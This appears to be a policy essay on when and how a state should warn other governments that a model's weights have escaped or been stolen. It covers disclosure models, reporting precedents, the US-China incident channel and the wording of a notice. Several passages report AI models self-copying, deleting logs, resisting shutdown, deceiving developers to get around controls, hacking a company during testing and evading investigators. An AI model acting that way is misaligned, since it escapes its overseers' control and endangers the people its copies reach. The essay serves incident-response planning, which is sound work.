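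Between rivals, F can be very large. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. A false warning that a rival's servers are running a dangerous system could also lead someone to act before anyone checks it.

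Better evidence raises q but may also raise C. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) found that more accurate tests do not necessarily lead to more reporting, because a country then loses more trade by reporting truthfully. A warning that names the escaped model and lists the servers it runs on is more useful to host states than a vague one, but it also gives them firmer grounds to blame the home state.

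### Whether to wait another day

Another day of checks may reveal a false alarm and spare the state the harm of disclosing it. But the copies may multiply during that day, and foreign help may become less effective.

Suppose that q is 0.6, disclosing a real event gains 40, and disclosing a false alarm loses 40. Disclosing now has an expected gain of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40, or 8, so it is better than never disclosing. But a check that settles the matter by tomorrow would avoid a 40% chance of losing 40, which is an expected loss of 16. Delay does harm only if the spread is real, which has a 60% chance, so waiting is better if a day's delay in a real case loses less than 16 / 0.6, or about 27. If the check would catch only half of all false alarms, it avoids an expected loss of 8, and the limit falls to about 13.

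The next table gives the loss for three doubling times. It assumes that help is worth 60 today and loses half its value each time the number of copies doubles.

| Doubling time | Loss from a day's delay | If the check settles the matter | If it catches half of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | Warn now | Warn now |
| 3 days | 12 | Wait | Close to even |
| 7 days | 6 | Wait | Wait |

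The assumption is crude because help may lose little value while there are few copies, then lose it quickly once copies reach a country that will not cooperate. The calculation also ignores the chance that someone else will reveal the event during the day. If there are ten copies and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the loss rises by about 1, which is just enough to favor an immediate warning in the table's close case.

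A check that could not change the decision can continue after the warning has gone out.

Some events may justify a warning before anyone has confirmed harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that any exfiltration of weights or loss of the developer's control should lead to immediate international coordination. They base this on the WHO's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. In their view, governments should not wait for harm when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A theft of weights often meets the last condition, because the developer can see that the weights were taken but not what the copies do abroad.

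California's law on advanced AI takes the opposite approach, since it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Their own proposal would not require proof of harm, but officials would still have to establish that the weights had been stolen. None of the ten incidents they used to test their criteria was a theft of weights, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the rule would produce.

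### Three cases

The cases below use invented numbers to show how the decision changes with the facts. In each, p is the chance of exposure within ten days.

| Case | B | p | C | R | B + pR | (1 − p)C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft contained at home | 0 | 15% | 100 | 60 | 9 | 85 | Silence |
| Copies in two friendly states | 50 | 60% | 40 | 80 | 98 | 16 | Disclosure |
| Rapid spread, and a rival helps | 120 | 50% | 300 | 100 | 170 | 150 | Disclosure, narrowly |
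| Rapid spread, and the rival refuses | 40 | 50% | 300 | 100 | 90 | 150 | Silence for now |

In the contained theft, an employee copies the weights to a server at a domestic cloud company, and the police seize it a few hours later. The logs show no further transfer. Foreign governments can do nothing useful, so the home state has little reason to tell them. A public trial would change this if prosecutors must describe the theft in open court, because exposure is then nearly certain. With p at 90%, the benefits of disclosure rise to 54 and its added cost falls to 10, so the government should inform its partners before the trial begins. The case for silence also depends on the logs being complete, because a single copy abroad could make foreign help valuable.

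In the case with two friendly states, a dozen copies are running on rented servers and doubling every week. C is low because allies are unlikely to retaliate and can keep a warning confidential. R is high because the home state has a lot of trust to lose. Disclosure would still be the better choice if the allies could offer no help, since avoiding the risk of the penalty is worth 48 and disclosure adds only 16 to the expected loss. It would also remain the better choice if an official were badly wrong about most of the numbers.

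The rapid spread is harder to judge. Copies are running in 20 countries, including a rival, and the number of copies doubles every three days. C is high because the rival may study the system, blame the home state for an attack or speed up its own AI programme.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models the last of these risks for two competing AI laboratories. One has verified evidence that its system is dangerous. If it publishes the evidence, defenders can protect themselves, but the rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if this happens, so they warn less often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. States have concerns besides competition, but those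 that lead in AI would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

That reason is weaker if the rival already has a copy, because it may be studying the weights and would then learn little about the home state's progress from a warning. C should include only what the rival would learn from the disclosure, such as who built the model and how far it has spread.

The advantage of silence also disappears quickly. If the rival refuses to help, the break-even chance of exposure is 65%. For a system that doubles every three days and has a 50% chance of exposure within ten days, that chance reaches 65% by about day twelve, and exposure is almost certain by day twenty. A government that stays silent in this case gains perhaps a week or two, while the copies multiply and the other 19 countries lose time they could have used to remove them.

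### What the numbers leave out

The rule counts only the home state's own losses, so a state could follow it correctly and still let great harm happen abroad. In Malani and Laxminarayan's (2007) model, from *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, the government likewise considers only deaths among its own residents, while the WHO considers deaths everywhere.

For example, suppose B is 10, p is 30%, R is 60 and C is 100. The benefits of disclosure are 28 and its added cost is 70, so the state stays silent. If a warning would also prevent harm of 200 in other countries, silence is a bad outcome for the world. The government would disclose if it gave foreign harm even a quarter of the weight it gives its own, since that would add 50 to the benefits. The case for disclosure is even stronger for the world as a whole, because part of C is advantage that the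 state loses and its rivals gain. The concealment penalty slightly narrows the gap between the state's interests and the world's, since victims abroad will punish a state more for hiding something that hurt them badly.

Officials also have interests of their own. Suppose B is 20, R is 60, C is 100 and there is a 60% chance that the event will come out within five years. The state should disclose, because the benefits of disclosure come to 56 and its added cost to 40. A minister who expects to leave office in a year may see only a 20% chance of exposure in that time. For the minister, the benefits are 32 and the added cost is 80. The decision should therefore not rest only with people whose careers would suffer from disclosure.

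Attitudes to risk can also change the decision. With B = 20, C = 100, R = 60 and p = 50%, disclosure brings a certain net loss of 80, and silence a 50% chance of losing 160. The cautious offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model would confess. But when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a similar choice in the 1970s, most preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. Officials who choose this way will stay silent more often than the rule recommends.

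The model also assumes that exposure reveals everything. But a host state might find copies and never learn where they came from. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. If exposure would cost only half of C, the break-even chance in the same example rises from 50% to 73%. Disclosure can also be partial. If a confidential warning to a few states costs 60 instead of 100, while full exposure would still cost 100, the break-even chance falls from 50% to 25%.

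Some losses, such as permanent loss of control, can't sensibly be given a figure. Gruetzemacher offers response plans only for incidents in which people can still regain control. If a system might pass beyond that point, help is valuable only before it does. An official can still compare permanent loss of control with the disclosure cost, C. If a warning reduces the chance of that loss by one percentage point, and the loss would be more than 100 times as bad as C, this alone justifies the warning.

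The same reasoning can count against disclosure. Warning a hostile nuclear power could raise the chance of war, and the harm from a war is just as hard to quantify. When both dangers are real, the official has to judge which danger's probability a warning would change more. Disease outbreaks and confessions to the police offer little evidence on that.

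## Deciding whom to tell, what to say and through which channel

A government that has decided to disclose must choose whom to tell first, because anyone it tells could help but could also leak. Suppose each foreign government has a 3% chance of leaking the news within a week. The chance of at least one leak that week is then 14% if five governments are told and 60% if thirty are. It makes sense to start with those that can remove the most copies of the system, and to tell the rest before they hear from someone else.

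| Whom to tell | When, if copies double every three days | What they can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies with copies on their servers | Within hours | Disconnect servers and search for more copies | Staff may talk or delete evidence |
| Host states | The same day | Seize private machines and order companies to act | One may keep a copy for itself |
| Allies with no known copies | Within a day or two | Search their own networks, block traffic, lend specialists | Leaks |
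| Rivals with no known copies | Before any public statement | Search their own networks | They learn about the home state's technology |
| The public | When people must act, or a leak is close | Unplug or update their devices | Nobody can take the news back |

The times are only suggestions, since no government is known to have faced this situation.

### From cloud companies to the public

The home state should tell cloud companies first because they are fast and need few facts. In the earlier example of 100 copies, they could remove 85 if they all cooperated. A company can find a server from its address and the account that rents it, without knowing whose model is running there. The home state should ask the company to save the server's disk and memory before deleting anything, because these may show who or what installed the copy.

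The companies should also cut off their servers at the same moment. If the copies double every three days, spending twelve hours getting everyone ready is reasonable, unless a copy is already attacking something.

The home state should tell host states within hours of telling the companies on their territory. A minister who learns of the event from a local cloud company will wonder why the home state called the company and not the government. Only the host states can reach the other 15 copies, which are on private machines. The home state should give all the host states the same facts, since they will probably share what they are told.

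Allies with no known copies can wait a little longer to be told, but they can still help. They may find copies that the first searches missed, and they can block traffic to machines that nobody has reached yet. At this stage, telling a small group of allies with good technical agencies is more useful than calling a full alliance meeting.

A public warning becomes necessary when too many people must act to contact them individually. If the copies run on household TV boxes, the owners need to know which boxes to unplug. A public warning also makes sense when journalists or researchers are about to publish. Otherwise the home state does better to wait, partly because a copy with internet access could read the announcement and change whatever investigators are searching for.

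### When a rival should come first

A rival should come first if most of the copies run on its territory, because nobody else can remove them.

The rival should also be told first if copies of the system have entered its military networks, its power grid or anything connected with its nuclear weapons. Suppose its officers have a 10% chance each day of noticing the copies, and a 5% chance of retaliating if they do. Consulting allies for two days before telling the rival then adds a risk of about 1% that it retaliates for an intrusion nobody intended. If the rival has nuclear weapons, that is a large risk to take out of courtesy to allies.

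The home state's own countermeasures can create the same danger. If it puts its military cyber units on alert or blocks traffic from the rival's networks, the rival's intelligence services may notice without knowing why. The home state should call the rival before taking these measures.

If the rival's own intelligence service probably took the weights, the home state should first secure the copies elsewhere. It should still call the rival early if the rival could mistake the copies for an attack.

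### The channel between the United States and China

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such calls. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both governments. The White House announced on 25 September that they had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words the next day, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

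Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security in talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the summit, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He argued that the two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other. In a speech on 10 November, he also said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

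Openness and preventing misunderstandings in a crisis call for somewhat different arrangements. Openness requires engineers who regularly exchange technical details, including about minor incidents. Preventing a misunderstanding in a crisis requires someone who can pick up the phone at night and is senior enough for the other side to believe.

The White House's fact sheet on the US-China incident channel does not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The sentences announcing the channel also do not name an office to run it or set a deadline for warnings. An American official who learned of copies of the system in Shanghai would not know from them whether a theft of weights counted as an incident, whom to call or how soon. More formal rules may be hard to agree on. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and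 technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026).

Who runs the channel matters because earlier contacts suffered from the choice. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the US-China AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A permanent office staffed around the clock would be more likely to last.

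A working line is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Any agreement on AI incidents should therefore require states to acknowledge a message within, say, an hour.

In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on contacts for cyber incidents at three levels. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data. Their nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock, would pass formal questions and warnings. A direct telephone line would connect a senior official in the White House with one in the Kremlin. An AI channel could use the same structure, with engineers sharing signs that a copy of the system is present while senior officials explain what their government is doing.

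The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November seems to have added little to the incident channel. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but it is to cover the whole relationship, not just AI. Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel. The meeting lasted about an hour, amid disputes over AI chips. Ng expects the two to meet again in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

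Until the channel has a known operator, an official would have to use embassies, existing contacts between security agencies or a call between leaders. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which may improve military lines. But a warning about a commercial model may look more threatening coming from the military than from a civilian agency.

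### What two older rules would require for AI

Governments could take the missing triggers and deadlines from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted in September 1986, and from the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members revised after SARS.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | "Yes" to at least two of four questions; a few diseases always count |
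| Who receives the notice | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The WHO |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Trigger if copied for AI | Weights have left the developer's control and may do significant harm abroad | "Yes" to two adapted questions; theft of weights always counts |
| What is missing for AI | An agreed meaning of "significant" | An organisation to receive the notice |

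The nuclear convention has the more useful list of what to report. The state must first report the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the facility, the cause, the make-up and quantity of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring and the protective measures taken or planned. It must also send updates. For a spreading AI system, the equivalents would be the model involved, how it got out, how many copies investigators have found, how fast they are multiplying, and what the home state has already disconnected. A forecast of the spread would replace the weather report.

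The convention's weakness is that the state where the accident happened judges whether the release matters to other states, so a government that wants to stay silent can decide that it doesn't. The duty to notify also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, although a state may report them voluntarily. A similar AI treaty would probably leave out military models.

The health regulations leave less room for judgement. A government must consider whether the event could seriously affect public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, it must report the event. The last question is well chosen because governments often stay silent for fear of restrictions, and the regulations treat that risk as a reason to report.

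Adapted to AI, the questions would cover harm to people or essential services, novelty, spread across borders, and the likelihood that other states would block traffic or ban the developer's products. The incident with three rented servers in the opening example would clearly qualify, since it is unusual and has already crossed borders. The theft that police contained at home is less clear. Silence was the better choice for the state, but the theft is unusual and other states might restrict the developer if they knew about it. A strict reading would therefore require the state to warn them even though doing so is not in its own interest.

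The 24-hour limit starts only when the assessment is complete. Governments have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so three days can pass before they send a notice. In that time, copies that double every day would multiply by eight. A similar rule for AI would need a shorter limit, perhaps a few hours from the moment someone confirms that a copy is running outside the developer's control.

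The nuclear model would be easier to adopt soon. It needs a list of contact points and a standard form. The health model needs an international body that governments trust with embarrassing news, and no such body exists for AI.

### Duties that bind now

The main AI laws place duties on companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including when someone steals a model's weights or a model copies its own. Under the Act's definition, an incident generally counts as serious only after harm has happened, as Gomez and colleagues note, so a developer that has not signed the code might wait longer to report.

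California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a theft of weights only after it has caused harm. The only kind of event it covers before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

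Neither law requires the authority that receives a report to warn a foreign government. The European Commission may share information among EU members, but a report to an office in Sacramento could stay in the United States.

A general duty to warn comes from international law. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. When an emergency is likely to affect other states, Article 17 requires a state to notify them without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant information available. The articles never became a treaty, but many lawyers regard a duty to warn as part of customary law, which binds states without their signature. In 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines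 in its waters.

It is unclear whether this applies to AI, because the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The harm might qualify if a copy shut down a hospital's power supply, but probably not if it stole data or computing power. A government that preferred not to disclose such a theft could easily find a lawyer to argue that the articles did not apply.

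No treaty in force clearly obliges a state to tell another that an AI system has escaped. The closest binding rule applies within the EU, where the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires national authorities to inform other affected member states of significant incidents at the companies it covers, such as cloud companies. Under this rule, a German authority might have to warn France about copies of the system that were disrupting a cloud company in both countries, but it would not have to warn India.

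### A test for when to escalate

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework of eight criteria, including the immediate triggers (theft of weights and loss of control). An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

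| Criterion | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Does existing law exclude it, for instance as military? | If so, discard |
| 3. Did an AI system assist with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leave without permission, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | If so, assess them together |
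| 5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? | Levels 4 and 5 count as severe |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | If so, and the harm is severe, escalate |
| 7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, it has consequences across borders |
| 8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere? | If so, alert |

Copies on rented servers abroad would meet criterion 3. A model that escaped from a military laboratory might never be assessed against that criterion. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own but accept those in existing law, and criterion 2 would exclude such a case before anyone considered the weights.

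They tried the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, and Russian influence operations. Two led to an alert, one of them after a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded, including an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

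The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause, and had more trouble with slow harm to many people. This is mildly encouraging for applying it to a spreading AI system, which would usually have an identifiable start. But there were only ten cases, and the team made the judgements itself.

The wording of a trigger also matters when time is short. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that thresholds tied to legal concepts can be impractical under time pressure, and suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. For example, an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a model's weights are on a machine that the developer does not control, but not whether an incident is "a serious threat to international security".

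Gomez and colleagues chose to leave intent out of their criteria. Officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A government can therefore send a warning before it knows whether a thief or the model itself is causing the spread. But the receiving government will want to know about intent first.

### Accident or attack

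*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how much this question matters. About 50 people took part in all, roughly a third of them current or former US officials. They played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

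The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would consider it an act of war and want to move forces to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

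Four games with American players cannot predict what a real government would do, and the exercise cast the United States as the victim, not the home state. The conflict between the two responses would probably arise elsewhere too, since Chinese officials who found an American model in their power grid would face much the same choice as the players. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has similarly warned that other states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation.

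A first notice must make clear whether the home state ordered the event, and should state this separately from whether it was an accident. "We did not do this" may be true from the start even if "this was an accident" is not yet certain, because a third country or a criminal could have stolen the model and sent it.

A denial alone persuades few people, since an attacker would also issue one. Information that helps the recipient remove the copies is better evidence of innocence. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 20% chance that the home state is innocent. If innocent states send such information 90% of the time and attackers 10% of the time, receiving it raises that chance to 69%. The recipient can also check the information by looking at the server.

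### What the first notice should contain

The first notice should fit on one page, because a duty officer may have to act on it before any specialist arrives. For the opening example, it might read:

> An AI developer in our country has found copies of one of its unreleased models on three rented servers abroad. One of these servers is in your country, at the address below. Our government did not order or approve this. We do not yet know whether someone stole the model or it copied itself. Please disconnect this server from all networks at 18:00 UTC today, or immediately if it attacks anything. Leave it switched on, and do not run or copy the model. Please also search for other machines that show the signs listed in the attachment. There may be more copies than we have found, and we do not know how fast they are multiplying. Our duty officer will answer questions at any hour and will call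 you at midnight UTC, whether or not we have news.

The server should stay on because its memory may contain passwords, instructions or messages that vanish when the power goes off. Once disconnected from the network, it cannot install copies elsewhere. The owner of an ordinary household device can just unplug it.

The attached signs need more thought because a copy may differ from the original. The easiest sign to use is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If a file on a suspect machine has the same hash as the stolen weights, the two are almost certainly identical. But changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and compressing the model to fit a smaller machine changes nearly all the numbers. The developer should also include questions to which its model gives unusual answers. These can identify a compressed copy while it is running, though retraining may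 change the answers. Network addresses, login keys and account names can lead investigators to machines even if they cannot examine the weights there.

The request to disconnect should also cover any payment account or website that the copies share. If the home state knows which security hole the system uses, it should tell the recipient how to close it.

The first notice should leave out information the recipient doesn't need, such as the weights, the training methods and a full list of the model's abilities. It should also leave out how an intelligence service found the server, if the cloud company's own records can confirm the address. The home state can say how many other host states there are without naming them until they agree. The International Law Commission's articles allow a state to withhold information vital to its security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided that it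 cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can.

The disclosing state should not withhold a fact that would change what the recipient does in the next few hours. If the model has deleted logs or resisted a shutdown in tests, the engineers approaching the server need to know, even though the admission is embarrassing. The host state also needs to know about copies in other countries, because if it believes it has the only copy, it may disconnect that copy too early and alert whoever is running the others.

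The channel can matter as much as the wording, as OpenAI showed when it sent an email about Medicare to a public inbox. A sender should telephone a named official, send the text over a secure line and ask for confirmation. If the system has broken into government email, the sender should use an embassy or another network it has not reached. The sender should also give the technical signs directly to the host state's cybersecurity agency at the same time, so its engineers can begin searching while ministers confer.

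## What can go wrong after a warning and how to limit it

A clear notice that reaches the right officer can still backfire. The recipient may punish the home state, doubt its motives or keep a copy of the system. If earlier warnings turned out to be false, the recipient may not act at all.

### Punishment for the state that warns

In April 2009, a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States and then to almost every other country. The WHO advised governments not to restrict trade or travel, because it did not expect restrictions to stop the virus. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop 2016) found that 47 of the WHO's 193 member states imposed them anyway. Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring, though fear of the disease probably accounts for some of the loss.

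These states had agreed to follow the WHO's advice when they revised the health regulations in 2005. Worsnop attributes the breaches to domestic politics. A government that closes its border shows voters that it is doing something, which helps protect it from blame if the disease arrives. Democracies with weak health systems had the most to fear from voters, and they were the quickest and most likely to impose restrictions.

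The pattern returned with Ebola in 2014, when more than 40 countries restricted travel from the affected states against the WHO's advice. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that only two of them had done so before the WHO declared an international emergency. Almost half of all the countries that imposed restrictions did so within about two weeks of the declaration. The outbreak had already been severe for some time, so the declaration probably prompted some of the restrictions.

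*The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) found similar clusters of restrictions after the WHO's two main announcements about COVID-19, even after accounting for case numbers and media coverage. By the end of March 2020, every state bound by the regulations had imposed restrictions the WHO advised against. A public declaration of an AI emergency could set off bans in the same way, which is another reason to start with confidential notices.

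Countries that report a threat early can suffer for it, as Botswana and South Africa did in 2021. Their scientists identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus and quickly shared its genetic sequence, and South Africa announced the discovery on 25 November. The United Kingdom was the first to ban flights from the region. Three days after the announcement, 56 countries had travel measures in place, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *WHO advice for international traffic in relation to the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant*. The head of the WHO said the two countries were "being penalized by others for doing the right thing", as UN News reported in *COVID-19*.

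In SAnews' *SA engaging countries imposing travel bans*, South Africa's foreign ministry likened the travel bans to a punishment for being good at detecting variants. It complained that countries with cases unconnected to the region drew a very different reaction. IATA (2021), the airlines' association, also asked governments to lift the bans, though it had a commercial interest.

The bans may have delayed omicron a little, but they did not keep it out. By the time the United Kingdom lifted its ban on 15 December, omicron was the dominant variant there, according to the medical article *Omicron*. Southern Africa's tourism industry suffered badly. *The End of the Beginning?* adds that patients there were often the last to benefit from vaccines that relied on data from the region's scientists.

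Fear of such treatment seems to slow reporting. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) found that, for outbreaks between 1996 and 2009, the median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* found that governments' unwillingness to report and their inability to detect outbreaks both contributed to reporting delays from 1996 to 2014. Local officials can have the same motive. An epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described a tourist town that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak.

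But a country punished for one warning may still give another. South African scientists reported two more omicron variants, BA.4 and BA.5, within months of the travel bans. They worked in a research network that routinely published its data, whereas only a company and a few officials may know the facts about an escaped AI system.

The AI equivalent of a travel ban would be a ban on the developer's products. Governments can impose one quickly, as Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns. Other governments might exclude the developer from public contracts or stop using cloud companies from the home state. If Worsnop's explanation carries over, elected governments that cannot search their own networks would be the most likely to impose a ban, because they can announce one the same day.

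Such a ban would not remove any stolen copies, because they run without the developer. Blocking traffic from affected networks could help somewhat, just as Ge assumes border restrictions can help contain an outbreak early. The home state can reduce the risk of a general ban by asking for a specific measure, such as blocking a list of addresses for a week. Host states could also adopt a rule from the health regulations, which give a government 48 hours to justify restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice and three months to review them. For AI, a review after two weeks would make more sense.

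### Warnings that sound like advertising

A developer that says its model has escaped also implies that the model is powerful, so some listeners will suspect that the warning is meant as advertising. Xinhua, China's state news agency, raised this suspicion on 9 August in its analysis *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). By then Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in admitting that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

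A Chinese state agency has reasons to play down American achievements, but the critics it quoted were mostly British, and one was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for describing its Mythos model as too powerful to release widely. So American companies had given foreign readers grounds for doubt before any of them had a serious incident to report.

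Xinhua did not deny that the incidents happened, and it called for stronger safety rules. It also reported the UK AI Security Institute's tests of seven models, which recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The testers had switched off some safety filters and found no harm outside the tests. A foreign official who read the article could reasonably conclude that the danger was real but that the companies were exaggerating it, and might then pass a warning on for study when the sender wanted a server disconnected by evening.

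Governments also misread each other's warnings. On 7 March 2024, the US embassy in Moscow warned publicly that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and American officials said they had also warned Russia privately. On 19 March, President Vladimir Putin called such statements provocative and compared them to blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Russian officials later said the information had been too general, and the embassy's alert had covered only the following 48 hours. Distrust made a vague message easier to dismiss, though it was probably not the only reason the warning failed.

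A home state can make its warning more believable by giving details that the recipient can check within an hour, such as a server's address and the time of its last large transfer. The warning should come from a government agency and describe what the copies have done without calling the model advanced. The developer could also stop selling the model until the takedown is over, since a company that wanted publicity for its product would be unlikely to give up those sales.

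### Recipients that keep a copy

A host state that seizes a server also gets the weights on its disk. It can copy the weights in minutes, disconnect the server as promised and tell the home state that the job is done. The home state may never learn about the copy, or may learn about it only if a similar model appears later. Deleting the weights while foreign engineers watch proves little, because someone may have copied them beforehand.

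No publicly known case involves an escaped AI model, but hacking tools offer a close comparison. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that by March 2016, before the tools leaked online, a hacking group widely linked to China had used tools developed by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an NSA attack. Reusing a complete AI model found on a server would take much less work.

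Technical details shared for defence can also help attackers. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies early information about flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. In 2012, it expelled a Chinese member for leaking such information. In 2025, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time the company was telling members about them. Microsoft then stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code. Instead, it gave them a general written description, and only when the fix was ready.

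A home state could hold back information in a similar way, but each omission makes the takedown harder.

| What the notice leaves out | What this prevents | What it costs the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method of breaking into machines | The recipient using the method itself | Its engineers cannot test their own systems and must wait for a fix |
| Questions that identify the model | The recipient confirming which model it has | Compressed copies are harder to recognise |
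| Whose model it is | The recipient knowing how much the weights are worth | It may give the search a low priority |
| Addresses of copies in third countries | Its intelligence service reaching them first | Nobody there can trace links between the copies |

If the home state can send a fix, the attack method should usually be the first detail it withholds. If no fix exists, the recipient needs to know enough to protect against the attack by other means, and the home state may have to accept the risk of misuse. Withholding the server's address would make little sense, because the recipient needs it to disconnect the machine. If the host government is suspicious, the home state could give the address to the local cloud company and ask it to save the logs and delete the weights before telling the authorities. But local law may forbid this, and the host government will be angry if it finds out.

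Staying silent does not remove this risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a host state keeps a copy of the weights after a warning. Without a warning, it has a 50% chance of finding the server anyway. If it does, it has a 40% chance of keeping a copy, which is higher because nobody is asking what happened to the server. The overall risk is 20% either way, so in this example the fear of losing the weights is no reason to stay silent.

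### False and frequent alarms

Frequent alarms can reduce trust in the sender just as a false alarm does (part of F in the earlier model), even if each is technically correct. From 2002, the United States published a colour-coded terrorism threat level, which never fell to either of its two lowest settings. A constant warning gives people little idea of what to do differently. In 2011, the government replaced the colour-coded system with specific alerts that expire on a set date.

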